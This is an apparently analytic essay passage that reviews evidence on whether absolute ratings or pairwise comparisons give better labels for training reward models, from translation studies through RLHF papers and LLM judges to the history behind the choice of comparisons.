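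Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of label, using regression for the ratings and the Bradley–Terry loss for the comparisons. They tested each reward model by correlating its scores with how closely 1,314 new translations matched human ones. They also used the reward models to train a translation system and measured the result in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The system scored 27.0 before this training. They repeated the experiment with labels that a program calculated from an automatic quality score.

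| Source of labels | Correlation, ratings | Correlation, comparisons | BLEU, ratings | BLEU, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.13 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Automatic score | 0.26 | 0.13 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

Ratings did better than comparisons on both measures, though all the correlations are low. Kreutzer and colleagues argue that more reliable labels produce better reward models, which in turn produce better translations. But the gap between ratings and comparisons is at least as wide with automatic labels, which involve no human judges, so most of it must come from how the reward models learn.

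One likely cause is that the Bradley–Terry model has a separate zero point for each sentence, whereas ratings also show which sentences the systems translate badly. The correlation in the table presumably pools translations of many different sentences, which would put the Bradley–Terry model at a disadvantage even if it always preferred the right translation of a given sentence. The BLEU results are less open to this objection because they measure the translations people would read, but ratings lead by only 0.3 points there.

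Because only 800 translations had human labels, about four in five training batches came from a separate set of 90,000 translations with automatic scores. This probably made the two reward models more alike.

Ratings don't work with every group of judges. Kreutzer and other colleagues had earlier tried to improve a shopping site's translations of product titles by learning from 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale, but this failed. They blamed unreliable judgements, and the failure was one reason for the 2018 study. Recruited students who have read instructions are more like the annotators that chatbot developers employ than the site's users are.

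### Chatbot answers judged singly and in pairs

In 2023, *Peering Through Preferences* extended the question to chatbots by comparing single scores with direct choices, in addition to testing scores given singly and in pairs. Thirteen crowd workers scored 1,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers combined three workers' judgements of each answer and each pair, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer in each pair was also the one workers had chosen.

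The formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's text says 58%, but its tables show that this is the figure for GPT-3.5, a language model that did the same tasks.) The breakdown shows that people reversed their preferences less often than this high rate suggests.

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
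| One format gave a tie and the other did not | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

In three-quarters of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other did not. Many of the ties may come from the scale, because about 80% of the answers scored above 4, which leaves only three whole numbers to separate them. When the researchers measured agreement between workers, they rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 would both round to 5 and count as a tie, although a worker who saw the two answers together might clearly prefer one.

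When both formats favoured an answer, they favoured the same one in about 66% of pairs. Chance would give 50%, so this is poor agreement. Some of the disagreement reflects answers that were close in quality. The average gap in score was 1.58 points when the formats agreed and 1.28 when they conflicted, and the workers who compared answers were also more divided over the pairs on which the formats conflicted.

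Differences between people explain more of the disagreement between formats, because different workers did the rating and the comparing. The researchers measured how often a fourth worker's choice matched the majority choice of the other three, counting a tie on one side only as half a match, and got 62.7%. Under the same rule, ratings and choices agreed about 63% of the time (40.6% full matches plus half of the 45.0% with a tie on one side only). Ratings therefore agreed with choices about as well as one worker's choices agreed with those of three others.

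Format could still have a real effect. Combining three workers' judgements removes some noise, so if all the workers are judging the same quality, two panels of three should agree with each other more than one worker agrees with a panel. But the experiment cannot show how large the effect is, because it had no second panel of three in each format to measure how much two panels disagree when the format stays the same.

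The workers' explanations suggest what such an effect might look like. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with a word limit and several other rules. Neither answer followed all of them. Workers who rated the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, because the second broke more rules. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the second, and one called the first "kind of boring in comparison". Seeing the answers together may have shifted workers' attention from the instructions to which answer was more interesting.

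Generalising from this would be rash because the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare. The features that stand out in each format probably depend on the answers being judged.

### How the test format affects the winner

The researchers then tested whether the format of the labels affects the models trained on them. People had judged too few answers to train a reward model, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to produce 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. They trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the best of the 64. People then compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

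When people judged by direct choice, an answer picked at random from the 64 won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 points, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%, a gain of 11.2 points. When people scored each answer separately, training on ratings gave the larger gain, 5 points compared with 4.3 for training on comparisons.

The reversal under human ratings is too small to mean anything, since chance can move a win rate on 553 instructions by a couple of points. In the human data, training on comparisons did better in one test and about as well in the other. The pattern is clearer in a follow-up with a different type of reward model, where GPT-3.5 did both the labelling and the judging. The table shows win rates.

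| How GPT-3.5 judged the answers | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on ratings converted into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By separate ratings | 47.7% | 42.0% | 46% |
| By comparisons | 43.9% | 47.3% | 45% |

Each reward model did best when the test used the same format as its training labels. For the model in the last column, the researchers turned the ratings into pairwise labels and trained with the same loss as for real comparisons. This model still did better than the comparison-trained one when GPT-3.5 rated the answers, and worse when GPT-3.5 compared them. The advantage of matching formats therefore comes from what the judge responds to in each format, not from the choice between regression and the Bradley–Terry loss.

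*Peering Through Preferences* shows that premise 4 is harder to test than it looks. If a developer trains a model on comparisons and then measures success by how often people prefer it, the test favours the training method. Many standard chatbot evaluations measure success this way.

GPT-3.5's labels may differ from those of human annotators in some ways. It called 47% of pairs equal in comparisons, whereas people called 31% equal. The Bradley–Terry loss could not use these ties, so the comparison-based reward model was trained on only about half of the comparisons the researchers had paid for. The comparisons cost $600 and the ratings $150, partly because the researchers requested each comparison in both orders.

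### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

A fairer comparison needs human ratings and preferences for the same responses, in numbers large enough for training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provided this by adding preferences to an existing set of ratings. The data, from the chip company Nvidia, covered about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Three to five annotators read each prompt with both responses. They scored each response on five qualities, including helpfulness, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not call the responses equal, but they could reject both as invalid.

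The two kinds of label agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference between the two helpfulness scores. Agreement was much weaker among the crowd workers of 2023. Much of this contrast probably arose because the annotators here gave both kinds of label themselves, one straight after the other, and scored each response with the other in view. Their ratings therefore came from joint evaluation, so the dataset can show whether a developer should record scores or preferences, but not whether annotators judge better when they see two responses instead of one.

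Where both responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences, so an annotator who has given both responses a 3 may still find it easy to say which is better.

Wang and colleagues filtered the preferences heavily, keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair. They then dropped pairs whose three judgements were still far apart or had an average that rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, on a measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.49 before the filtering and 0.88 after it, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. Discarding judgements that disagree raises agreement in any format, and the researchers also discarded pairs without a clear winner, so the higher figure does not show that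 preferences are more reliable than ratings.

They then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks. Each task contains a better and a worse response, and a reward model succeeds if it scores the better one higher. The overall score is the average of the scores for four categories of task.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
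|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength as a required gap | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into pairs | 92.9 |

Ordinary pairwise labels did worse than ratings by 1.5 points. Most of the gap disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the strength of each preference, provided they used it in the right way. If $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other, the two losses are

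$$L_{\text{gap}} = -\log g(\Delta - m) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{weighted}} = -m\,\log g(\Delta)$$

where $g$ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry loss. The first loss requires the model to put a much better response about three units ahead. If the model puts it one unit ahead, which is the right order, the loss is still 2.13. With the second loss it is 0.94. The second does not set a required distance but makes the model pay more for mistakes about important differences. If the model has a "much better" pair the wrong way round by three units, the second loss is 9.15, compared with 6.00 for the first. Annotators are also less likely to be wrong about large differences, so the weighting relies most on the labels that are most trustworthy.

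These results fit the earlier argument that a pairwise label leaves out how much better one answer is, but they do not show that ratings are better than preferences in general. With about 3,000 tasks, chance could produce a difference of 0.3 points. The researchers also reported each model's best result from several saved versions, which adds to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two formats perform about equally well if training uses all the information in the labels.

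Using both worked best. A reward model trained first on ratings and then on weighted preferences scored 93.7. In the last row of the table, the second stage used pairs made from the old ratings, and the score did not improve, so the gain came from new information in the preferences and not from the extra training. But the gain is small, and the score fell to 93.3 when the researchers removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with prompts in RewardBench. They also reached 94.1 by shifting the model's weights further in the direction the second stage had moved them, and that model topped the public leaderboard in October 2024.

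Cleaning the labels mattered at least as much as their format. When Wang and colleagues kept the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, the combined model's score dropped from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used every annotator's judgement instead of the three most similar, it dropped further, to 92.3. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from collecting several judgements of each pair than from changing what annotators record.

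Ratings have a practical advantage that RewardBench cannot measure. The reward model trained on helpfulness scores outputs values between about 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can use it to discard every response below 3. The best combined model's scores for the RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and they have no fixed zero from which to set such a threshold.

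### Training a chatbot on the two kinds of label

Wang and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation to train two chatbots directly on the labels, one on the real preferences and the other on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then judged both on three sets of prompts.

| Test | How GPT-4 Turbo judged | Real preferences | Ratings converted into pairs |
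|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Score from 1 to 10 | 8.66 | 8.61 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Comparison with another chatbot | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Arena Hard | Comparison with another chatbot | 52.8 | 47.7 |

The researchers take this as support for collecting preferences when a developer plans to train on pairs. But the advantage is large only on the two tests that use comparisons, and almost disappears on MT-Bench, which uses scores. *Peering Through Preferences* would predict this pattern, although MT-Bench has only 160 prompts and may not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. The experiment is also unfair to ratings, since converting them into pairs discards every pair with equal scores and, in the version of the method compared here, the size of every other difference.

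### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, for both evaluation and training. Whether a model judges better by comparing or by rating is a separate question from whether people do, because a model does not get tired and has no memory of the last answer it scored unless that answer is in its context.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to read two responses and pick one, using labels that recorded which response was preferred but not by how much. It scored 90.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for a reward model that was trained on the same kind of label but scored each response separately. When the model had to write a justification before choosing, it scored no higher than 88.1. Wang and colleagues suspect that choosing is harder than scoring because the model has to evaluate both responses and then compare the results.

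Comparing answers also makes model judges easier to distract with style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested this by taking pairs of chatbot answers and having a language model rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering style, without changing its facts. Four open-weight models then judged the answers again. The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two, and in about 9% when they scored each one separately.

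A judge that gives almost every answer the same score would also be hard to distract, so stability alone does not make a judge good. The researchers ran a second test in which a program could check which answer was better. The prompts set rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or certain keywords, and the researchers told the judges to consider only those rules. Before any rewriting, judges in both formats usually identified the answer that followed the rules. After the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, judges that compared answers made many more mistakes, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two of the three rules, while judges that scored answers separately remained about as accurate as before.

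Comparisons can also turn an irrelevant difference between answers into a preference. When two answers both followed all the rules, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons, although the instructions allowed ties. Human ratings have the opposite problem, because a coarse scale hides real differences between answers.

It is unclear how far this applies to people. In *Peering Through Preferences*, the answers that people chose and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort their annotators' written reasons, and found that 5.9% involved style and 1.4% involved flattery or agreement with the user. But people may not know or admit that a confident tone swayed them, and these annotators had detailed guidelines that put instruction-following and correctness first.

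A more recent study, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), found an advantage for comparing. The researchers wanted chatbots to vary their approach to personal problems, comforting some people and challenging others. They used replies from Reddit users as a guide and needed to measure how closely a chatbot's approach matched the human one. One method scored each reply separately for how comforting it was and how well it supported the person's own realistic choice, then subtracted one reply's scores from the other's. The other method showed both replies to a model judge and asked it how they differed.

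The researchers tested separate scoring and direct comparison with two judges, Gemma and Qwen, on six replies to each of 300 situations. The two judges' preferences among the replies to a situation correlated at 0.36 when they scored replies separately and at 0.71 when they compared them directly. Direct comparison also raised the judges' agreement on which of two replies was closer to the human one from 75% to 88% of cases. If the judges' errors are independent, the correlations imply that separate scores contained about four times as much error, relative to the real differences between replies, as direct comparisons did.

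This is better evidence for a fixed reference point than for pairwise labels. The judge compared every chatbot reply with the same human reply and reported the size of the difference as well as its direction. Laming's work would predict such a gain.

### Separate scores as a reward

Kumar and colleagues used separate scores to measure the quality of the advice. A model judge applied a rubric like those examiners use, rating each reply from 1 to 7 on five criteria: tone, understanding of the situation, honesty about it, potential harm and unnecessary length. They reversed the scores for harm and length, and used the average of all five as the reward for training the chatbot.

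The rubric scores were usable but far from perfect, correlating with people's average ratings at between 0.29 and 0.63, depending on the criterion and the judge. The judges agreed with the majority of human rankings on 72–73% of pairs. A reward also has to remain accurate while a model learns to exploit it. To test this, the researchers had Gemma pick the best of 64 replies and had Qwen score the same choices. Qwen's scores showed 56% of the improvement in quality that Gemma's did, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely the approach matched the human reply. The two models agreed more closely on the improvement in quality during actual training, when Gemma's average quality score rose from 5.10 to 5.48 and Qwen's, which played no part in the training, rose from 5.05 to 5.46.

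The most successful chatbot first learned the approach from selected replies and then trained on the rubric reward. In a blind test, 159 people with experience of giving advice expected it to help more in the long term than the original chatbot. They liked the two chatbots' replies about equally as immediate responses, but thought the new chatbot was more likely to do harm.

The study shows that a reward built from absolute ratings can work in 2026, at least for advice, but not that ratings work better than comparisons. Of the 13 training methods Kumar and colleagues tried, some used the rubric scores directly as a reward and one used them to pick a better and a worse reply for preference training, but none used direct comparisons of quality. To test the format, a model judge, or preferably people, would need to both rate and compare the same replies, then evaluate the chatbots trained on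 each kind of label using both ratings and comparisons.

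## The reasons given for pairwise labels in reward modelling

Premise 5 is the historical claim that the builders of reward models chose comparisons because of the evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate. A reader can check this by looking in each of their papers for the reason the researchers give, the studies they cite for it, and anything they measured themselves. The three do not always match, because a researcher may give a sensible reason without citing anything, or cite a sound study of a different question.

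### Scores from a trainer

Researchers already had a score-based method for training agents on human judgements. In TAMER (Knox and Stone, 2009), a person watches the agent and marks its actions as they happen. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey that Stone co-wrote, describes the marks as +1 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. This is absolute rating on a three-point scale. The agent learns to predict the mark for every possible action and takes the one with the highest prediction. An agent trained with a later version of the method learned to do a task better than its human trainers.

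Such marks can depend on how well the agent usually performs, a weakness that comparisons avoid. A trainer may praise a robot for its first step and ignore the same step a day later, when the robot usually manages five. A reward model that treats both responses as measurements of the same quality will learn a value somewhere between the two. To allow for this, in 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues designed a method called COACH that interprets each mark as a judgement of how much better or worse the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues argue for comparisons on the grounds that a rating depends on an unstated baseline, whereas the researcher can control the baseline in a comparison. Laming's work on judgement leads to much the same argument, but they cite MacGlashan and colleagues for it.

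Preference-based reinforcement learning dates from 2011. Kaufmann and colleagues credit groups led by Akrour and by Cheng with introducing it independently. The original idea was to replace numerical rewards with qualitative feedback, such as a judgement of which of two behaviours is better. Researchers first used this feedback to adjust an agent's behaviour directly, and only later to train a reward model. Fürnkranz and colleagues, who set out a general framework in 2012, asked for comparisons of single states or actions.

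In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) say that their algorithm follows the approach of Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for judgements closely follows Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012). Wilson and colleagues drew their "human" answers from the statistical model that their method assumed, so their study could not show that people compare reliably. Christiano and colleagues note that it was unclear whether the method would work with real feedback.

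Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues instead used clips lasting one or two seconds, and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as many hours.

### The observation of 2017

The clips showed simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched two clips, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't compare them. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

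Christiano and colleagues write in their introduction that they chose comparisons because they found them easier for people "in some domains" and equally useful for learning what people want. They later say their main motivation was that they found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", especially for the robots and for behaviours that nobody had a formula for, such as a backflip.

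The second statement is a version of premise 1, but the researchers give no data for it. They do not say which scale they tried, how many people tried it or how much the scores varied. They themselves labelled the backflip and the other behaviours that had no formula, so the observation may come partly from their own attempts at scoring. Collecting data would have been quick. They trained each robot on 700 human comparisons, and a contractor spending five seconds per clip could have scored 700 clips in under an hour.

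The statement also has no citation. The paper cites two works of psychology, by Luce and by Shepard, for the formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. That formula describes how people choose between two things of given value and has no bearing on whether they would have done worse at rating them. The reference list omits Thurstone, as well as Shah and colleagues, who had cited psychology and exam research three years earlier and had tested both formats on paid workers.

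Christiano and colleagues did make an assumption about how often people err when they compare. They supposed that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, so that the probability of choosing the first clip becomes

$$0.9\,g(\Delta) + 0.05$$

where $\Delta$ is the first clip's total reward minus the second's and $g$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. However large the difference, the predicted probability never exceeds 95%. They justify the adjustment by saying that people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, but they give no source for the 10%.

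Christiano and colleagues came closest to measuring reliability when they compared human answers with those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. In many of the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 3,300 from the program. An annotator who is wrong 11% of the time conveys half as many bits per comparison as one who is never wrong, and an annotator who is wrong 8% of the time conveys 60% as many. Error rates of this size could therefore account for the results, though Christiano and colleagues also mention disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling. On one task the human answers worked better than the program's, because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

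A similar rough estimate suggests that InstructGPT's annotators were wrong about 16% of the time. Telling which of two robots is walking better is probably easier than telling which of two summaries is better, so the observation about robots needed to be checked again on text. The robot experiment also cannot show whether scores would have been worse, because nobody scored the clips.

### Perfect scores against perfect comparisons

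Christiano and colleagues tested scores against comparisons, with a program supplying the labels instead of people. They trained one reward model by regression to predict the exact total reward of each clip, as reported by the program, and another on the program's comparisons. On the robot tasks, with 700 labels, comparisons worked much better. On the Atari games, with 5,500 labels, the two methods often performed differently, but neither was consistently better.

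For robots, the advantage of comparisons over scores must have come from the training. The scores were exact totals with no human error, and they contained more information, since every comparison can be worked out from them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that regression worked poorly because the size of the rewards varied so much.

Suppose three clips have true rewards of 1, 2 and 100. One reward model predicts 2, 1 and 100, and another predicts 1, 2 and 90. The first puts two clips in the wrong order but has a total squared error of 2, while the second orders every clip correctly but has a total squared error of 100, so regression strongly favours the first model. The Bradley–Terry loss favours the second, because summed over the three pairs it is 1.31 for the first model and 0.31 for the second.

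The Atari results fit this explanation. The researchers had clipped the rewards in those games, in effect keeping only whether each was positive or negative, which removed the problem of scale. Comparisons no longer had a consistent advantage, although the games differ from the robot tasks in other ways.

This problem is much smaller on a scale from 1 to 7, because no prediction within the scale can miss by more than 6 points. The test is therefore a weak reason to avoid regression on ratings of chatbot answers, though it is a good reason to avoid regression on raw rewards that vary widely. When Kreutzer and colleagues trained reward models on five-point ratings of translations, regression did better than the Bradley–Terry loss.

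The paper therefore contains two reasons for preferring comparisons, and they support each other less than they seem to. The first concerns people and has no published data behind it, while the second concerns regression and has data, but with labels from a program that never made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues kept the two separate, giving the first as their motivation and running the simulated test to find out how the choice affected performance.

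### From clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Three of them, including Christiano, had worked on the 2017 paper. The group chose comparisons, according to a footnote, because people in early experiments had found it hard to make consistent "fine-grained quantitative distinctions" when asked for an absolute number, and tests on synthetic tasks had confirmed that comparisons were "almost as useful" as absolute numbers.

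The footnote contains no figures, cites no study, and makes a more modest case than later writers did. A developer could also give people who struggle with fine distinctions a coarser scale. "Almost as useful" implies that comparisons were slightly less useful than exact scores as training data. On this account, the researchers gave up a little information to get more consistent answers.

Annotators picked the best of four continuations of a text, so the labels were not strictly pairwise. Reading the text once for four options takes less time than reading it for each pair. Each choice conveys at most two bits and settles three of the six possible pairs. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss extended to four items.

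The answers were not very consistent either. The next table gives agreement rates from this paper and its successor, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two. The "above chance" columns rescale each rate so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

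| | Best of four, 2019 | Above chance | Better of two, 2020 | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with one another | 60% | 0.47 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Annotators with researchers, on summaries | 46% | 0.28 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Annotators with researchers, on positive tone | 38% | 0.17 | – | – |

Researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, but annotators' agreement with the researchers roughly doubled on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had changed how they managed annotators. They hired and trained annotators directly, explained disagreements, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest annotators. The texts and models also differed, so the improvement may have other causes. Annotators made comparisons in both projects, but this alone had not produced reliable labels in the first.

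Comparison had not produced valid labels either. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarising models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators liked the results, perhaps because some of them checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Stiennon and colleagues recall that the annotators were happy with these summaries but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

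Stiennon and colleagues were the first in this series to cite a study for their choice. In another footnote, they write that recent work supports collecting comparisons instead of ratings, citing one example, a 2019 paper by Li, Weston and Roller on evaluating dialogue systems. That paper appeared two years after Christiano and colleagues adopted comparisons, so it cannot have been the original reason for using them. Stiennon and colleagues also cite Likert's 1932 work on measuring attitudes for their seven-point rating scale, but nothing by Thurstone. They cite the failed attempt to learn from a shopping site's star ratings, but not the later study in which Kreutzer and colleagues compared the two formats.

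The same team used absolute ratings to measure how good the summaries were. Following a written guide, annotators scored them from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary that stated anything absent from the post could score at most 5 for accuracy. The best model's summaries got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, and summaries written by people did so 23% of the time. Comparisons could not have supplied those figures. Trained annotators on the project thus gave both kinds of judgement on summaries of Reddit posts. Their agreement rates for each kind would have been direct evidence on the choice of pairwise labels, but the footnote defending that choice relies on another group's paper.

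Even when comparing summaries, annotators used a nine-point scale to mark how confident they were that one was better. The loss function used only the winner, but the researchers used the confidence marks to select labels for testing reward models. They set a separate threshold for each annotator, at the confidence level where they expected her to agree with them 80% of the time. Annotators evidently used the confidence scale differently, as they do with absolute ratings.

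InstructGPT followed in 2022, from a team that included several people who had worked on the summaries. They trained its reward model on rankings even though the annotators had already rated the same outputs, so the reason was not to save the annotators the work of rating.

When the method moved from robots to text, it also lost the comparisons between different situations. The clips used in 2017 generally began in different situations, so an annotator might compare a robot in mid-stride with one that had just fallen over. Christiano and colleagues say that this made the answers harder to interpret, but it also placed different situations on one scale. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare continuations of the same text, and their successors compared answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own zero point.

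### How the claim came to look settled

Later writers state the advantage of comparisons more confidently than the people who introduced them. Zhang and colleagues, in 2019, call it "more natural" to ask people for preferences when a task is hard to demonstrate or to judge one action at a time. They cite no study of ratings. Their argument also combines two differences between TAMER and the 2017 method. A person rates single actions in TAMER but compares clips in the 2017 method. A clip shows what the actions led to, whether the person rates it or compares it with another.

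Christiano and colleagues had tested part of this by training their robots on comparisons of single frames instead of clips. Performance fell sharply, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. Some of the advantage that Zhang and colleagues attribute to preferences may therefore come from using clips.

*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to evaluate language models with fewer human judgements, states without a citation that people often consider pairwise evaluation less subjective and more consistent. The next sentence reasonably cites Thurstone as the origin of head-to-head comparison. A hurried reader could easily take that citation as support for the claim about consistency, although Thurstone's law does not cover ratings.

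Boubdir and colleagues' annotators agreed about 70% of the time. They could choose a winner or select "both good" or "both bad", and these last two options are crude absolute ratings. The researchers counted both as ties, which discarded the difference between two good answers and two bad ones.

Kaufmann and colleagues cite Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), *Ratings are Overrated!*, for their statement that comparisons reduce bias, inconsistency and subjectivity. That paper is a short review of questionnaires in which people report their own emotions, preferences or experience of using a device. It contains no new data. Yannakakis and Martínez reported that more than 80% of the quantitative user studies at a leading conference relied on ratings, and they wrote the review to persuade the field to change.

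The most relevant evidence in the review is a 2011 study by Yannakakis and Hallam, which used two datasets in which the same participants had both rated and ranked. They found that ratings were less consistent than rankings and depended more on the order of the items. The comparison is fair because the same people used both formats, and it supports premise 1 for reports of one's own experience. Another study in the review, by Metallinou and Narayanan, favours ranking for annotating emotion. None of this evidence involved long texts or judges with a written guide. Unlike an annotator checking a summary for invented findings, a participant reporting which device felt easier to use is the final authority on the answer.

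Much of the review concerns how to analyse ratings, and that part gives no reason to stop collecting them. Yannakakis and Martínez argue that the numbers on a rating scale only show order. The step from 4 to 5 may be larger than the step from 3 to 4, so an average of ratings has no clear meaning. One person's 5 may also be another's 4. They recommend that researchers who have only ratings convert each person's ratings into pairs, without comparing one person's numbers with another's. A developer could do this by collecting scores from 1 to 7 and training on the pairs they imply, as Wang and colleagues later did with ratings of chatbot answers.

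The objection to treating ratings as numbers is also a weaker argument for pairwise labels in reward modelling than it may seem. A reward model trained on comparisons still produces numbers, and another model is trained to raise them. The spacing between those numbers comes from the logistic formula, which is also an assumption.

Straight after this citation, Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Tien and colleagues on the weaknesses of reward models trained on comparisons. Because each label carries so little information, such a model can reward irrelevant features that happen to accompany the better behaviour. But to support the claim that comparisons are more reliable, the survey cites a review that rests on a few studies of emotion and experience. This evidence does not include the observation that led Christiano and colleagues to use comparisons.

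### Weighing the explanations

These papers give almost no support to the idea that psychology or exam research persuaded the builders of reward models to use pairwise labels. Some of them may have read Thurstone without citing him, since researchers often leave out what they regard as obvious. But Christiano and colleagues cited psychologists for their choice formula, and they would probably have cited evidence from psychology for avoiding scores too if it had been their reason.

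The researchers' own experience is the most likely reason they chose pairwise labels. They called it their main motivation in 2017, and an overlapping team gave a similar reason in 2019. It is also plausible given their tasks. Someone who sees two seconds of a half-trained robot has little idea what would deserve a 5. The agent also improved during labelling, so a trainer's standards could easily have drifted, as they did with TAMER. Both problems are smaller for an annotator with a written guide and a batch of finished summaries.

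Comparisons probably stayed in use partly because they were statistically easier to learn from, but this seems a weak motive for choosing them. If the researchers had chosen them on that basis, they would have had little reason to describe them as "equally useful" or "almost as useful". The large advantage in their simulated test applied only to the robot tasks, and they presented it as a finding about their choice rather than a reason for it.

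As the method moved into language models, the choice of pairwise labels owed more to precedent. Ziegler and colleagues write that the question they asked annotators follows the 2017 paper, and InstructGPT followed the two papers on text. Researchers also drew on experience, since many of the same people worked on successive projects and knew what had gone wrong in the earlier ones. They changed the number of options, the training of annotators and the way they recorded confidence. But none of these papers reports an experiment in which people both rated and compared the same texts to find out which labels made the better reward model, although Kreutzer and colleagues had published one for translation in 2018.

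Premise 5 is therefore false if "evidence" means published research on human judgement. A weaker version is probably true, in which the builders noticed that people gave inconsistent scores and switched to comparisons, which seemed to work better. That reason concerns reliability, so it would be unfair to say they chose comparisons merely for convenience. However, the phrase "easier to provide consistent comparisons" combines consistency with ease, and without the scores from those early experiments, nobody outside the team can tell how much of the difference was due to each.
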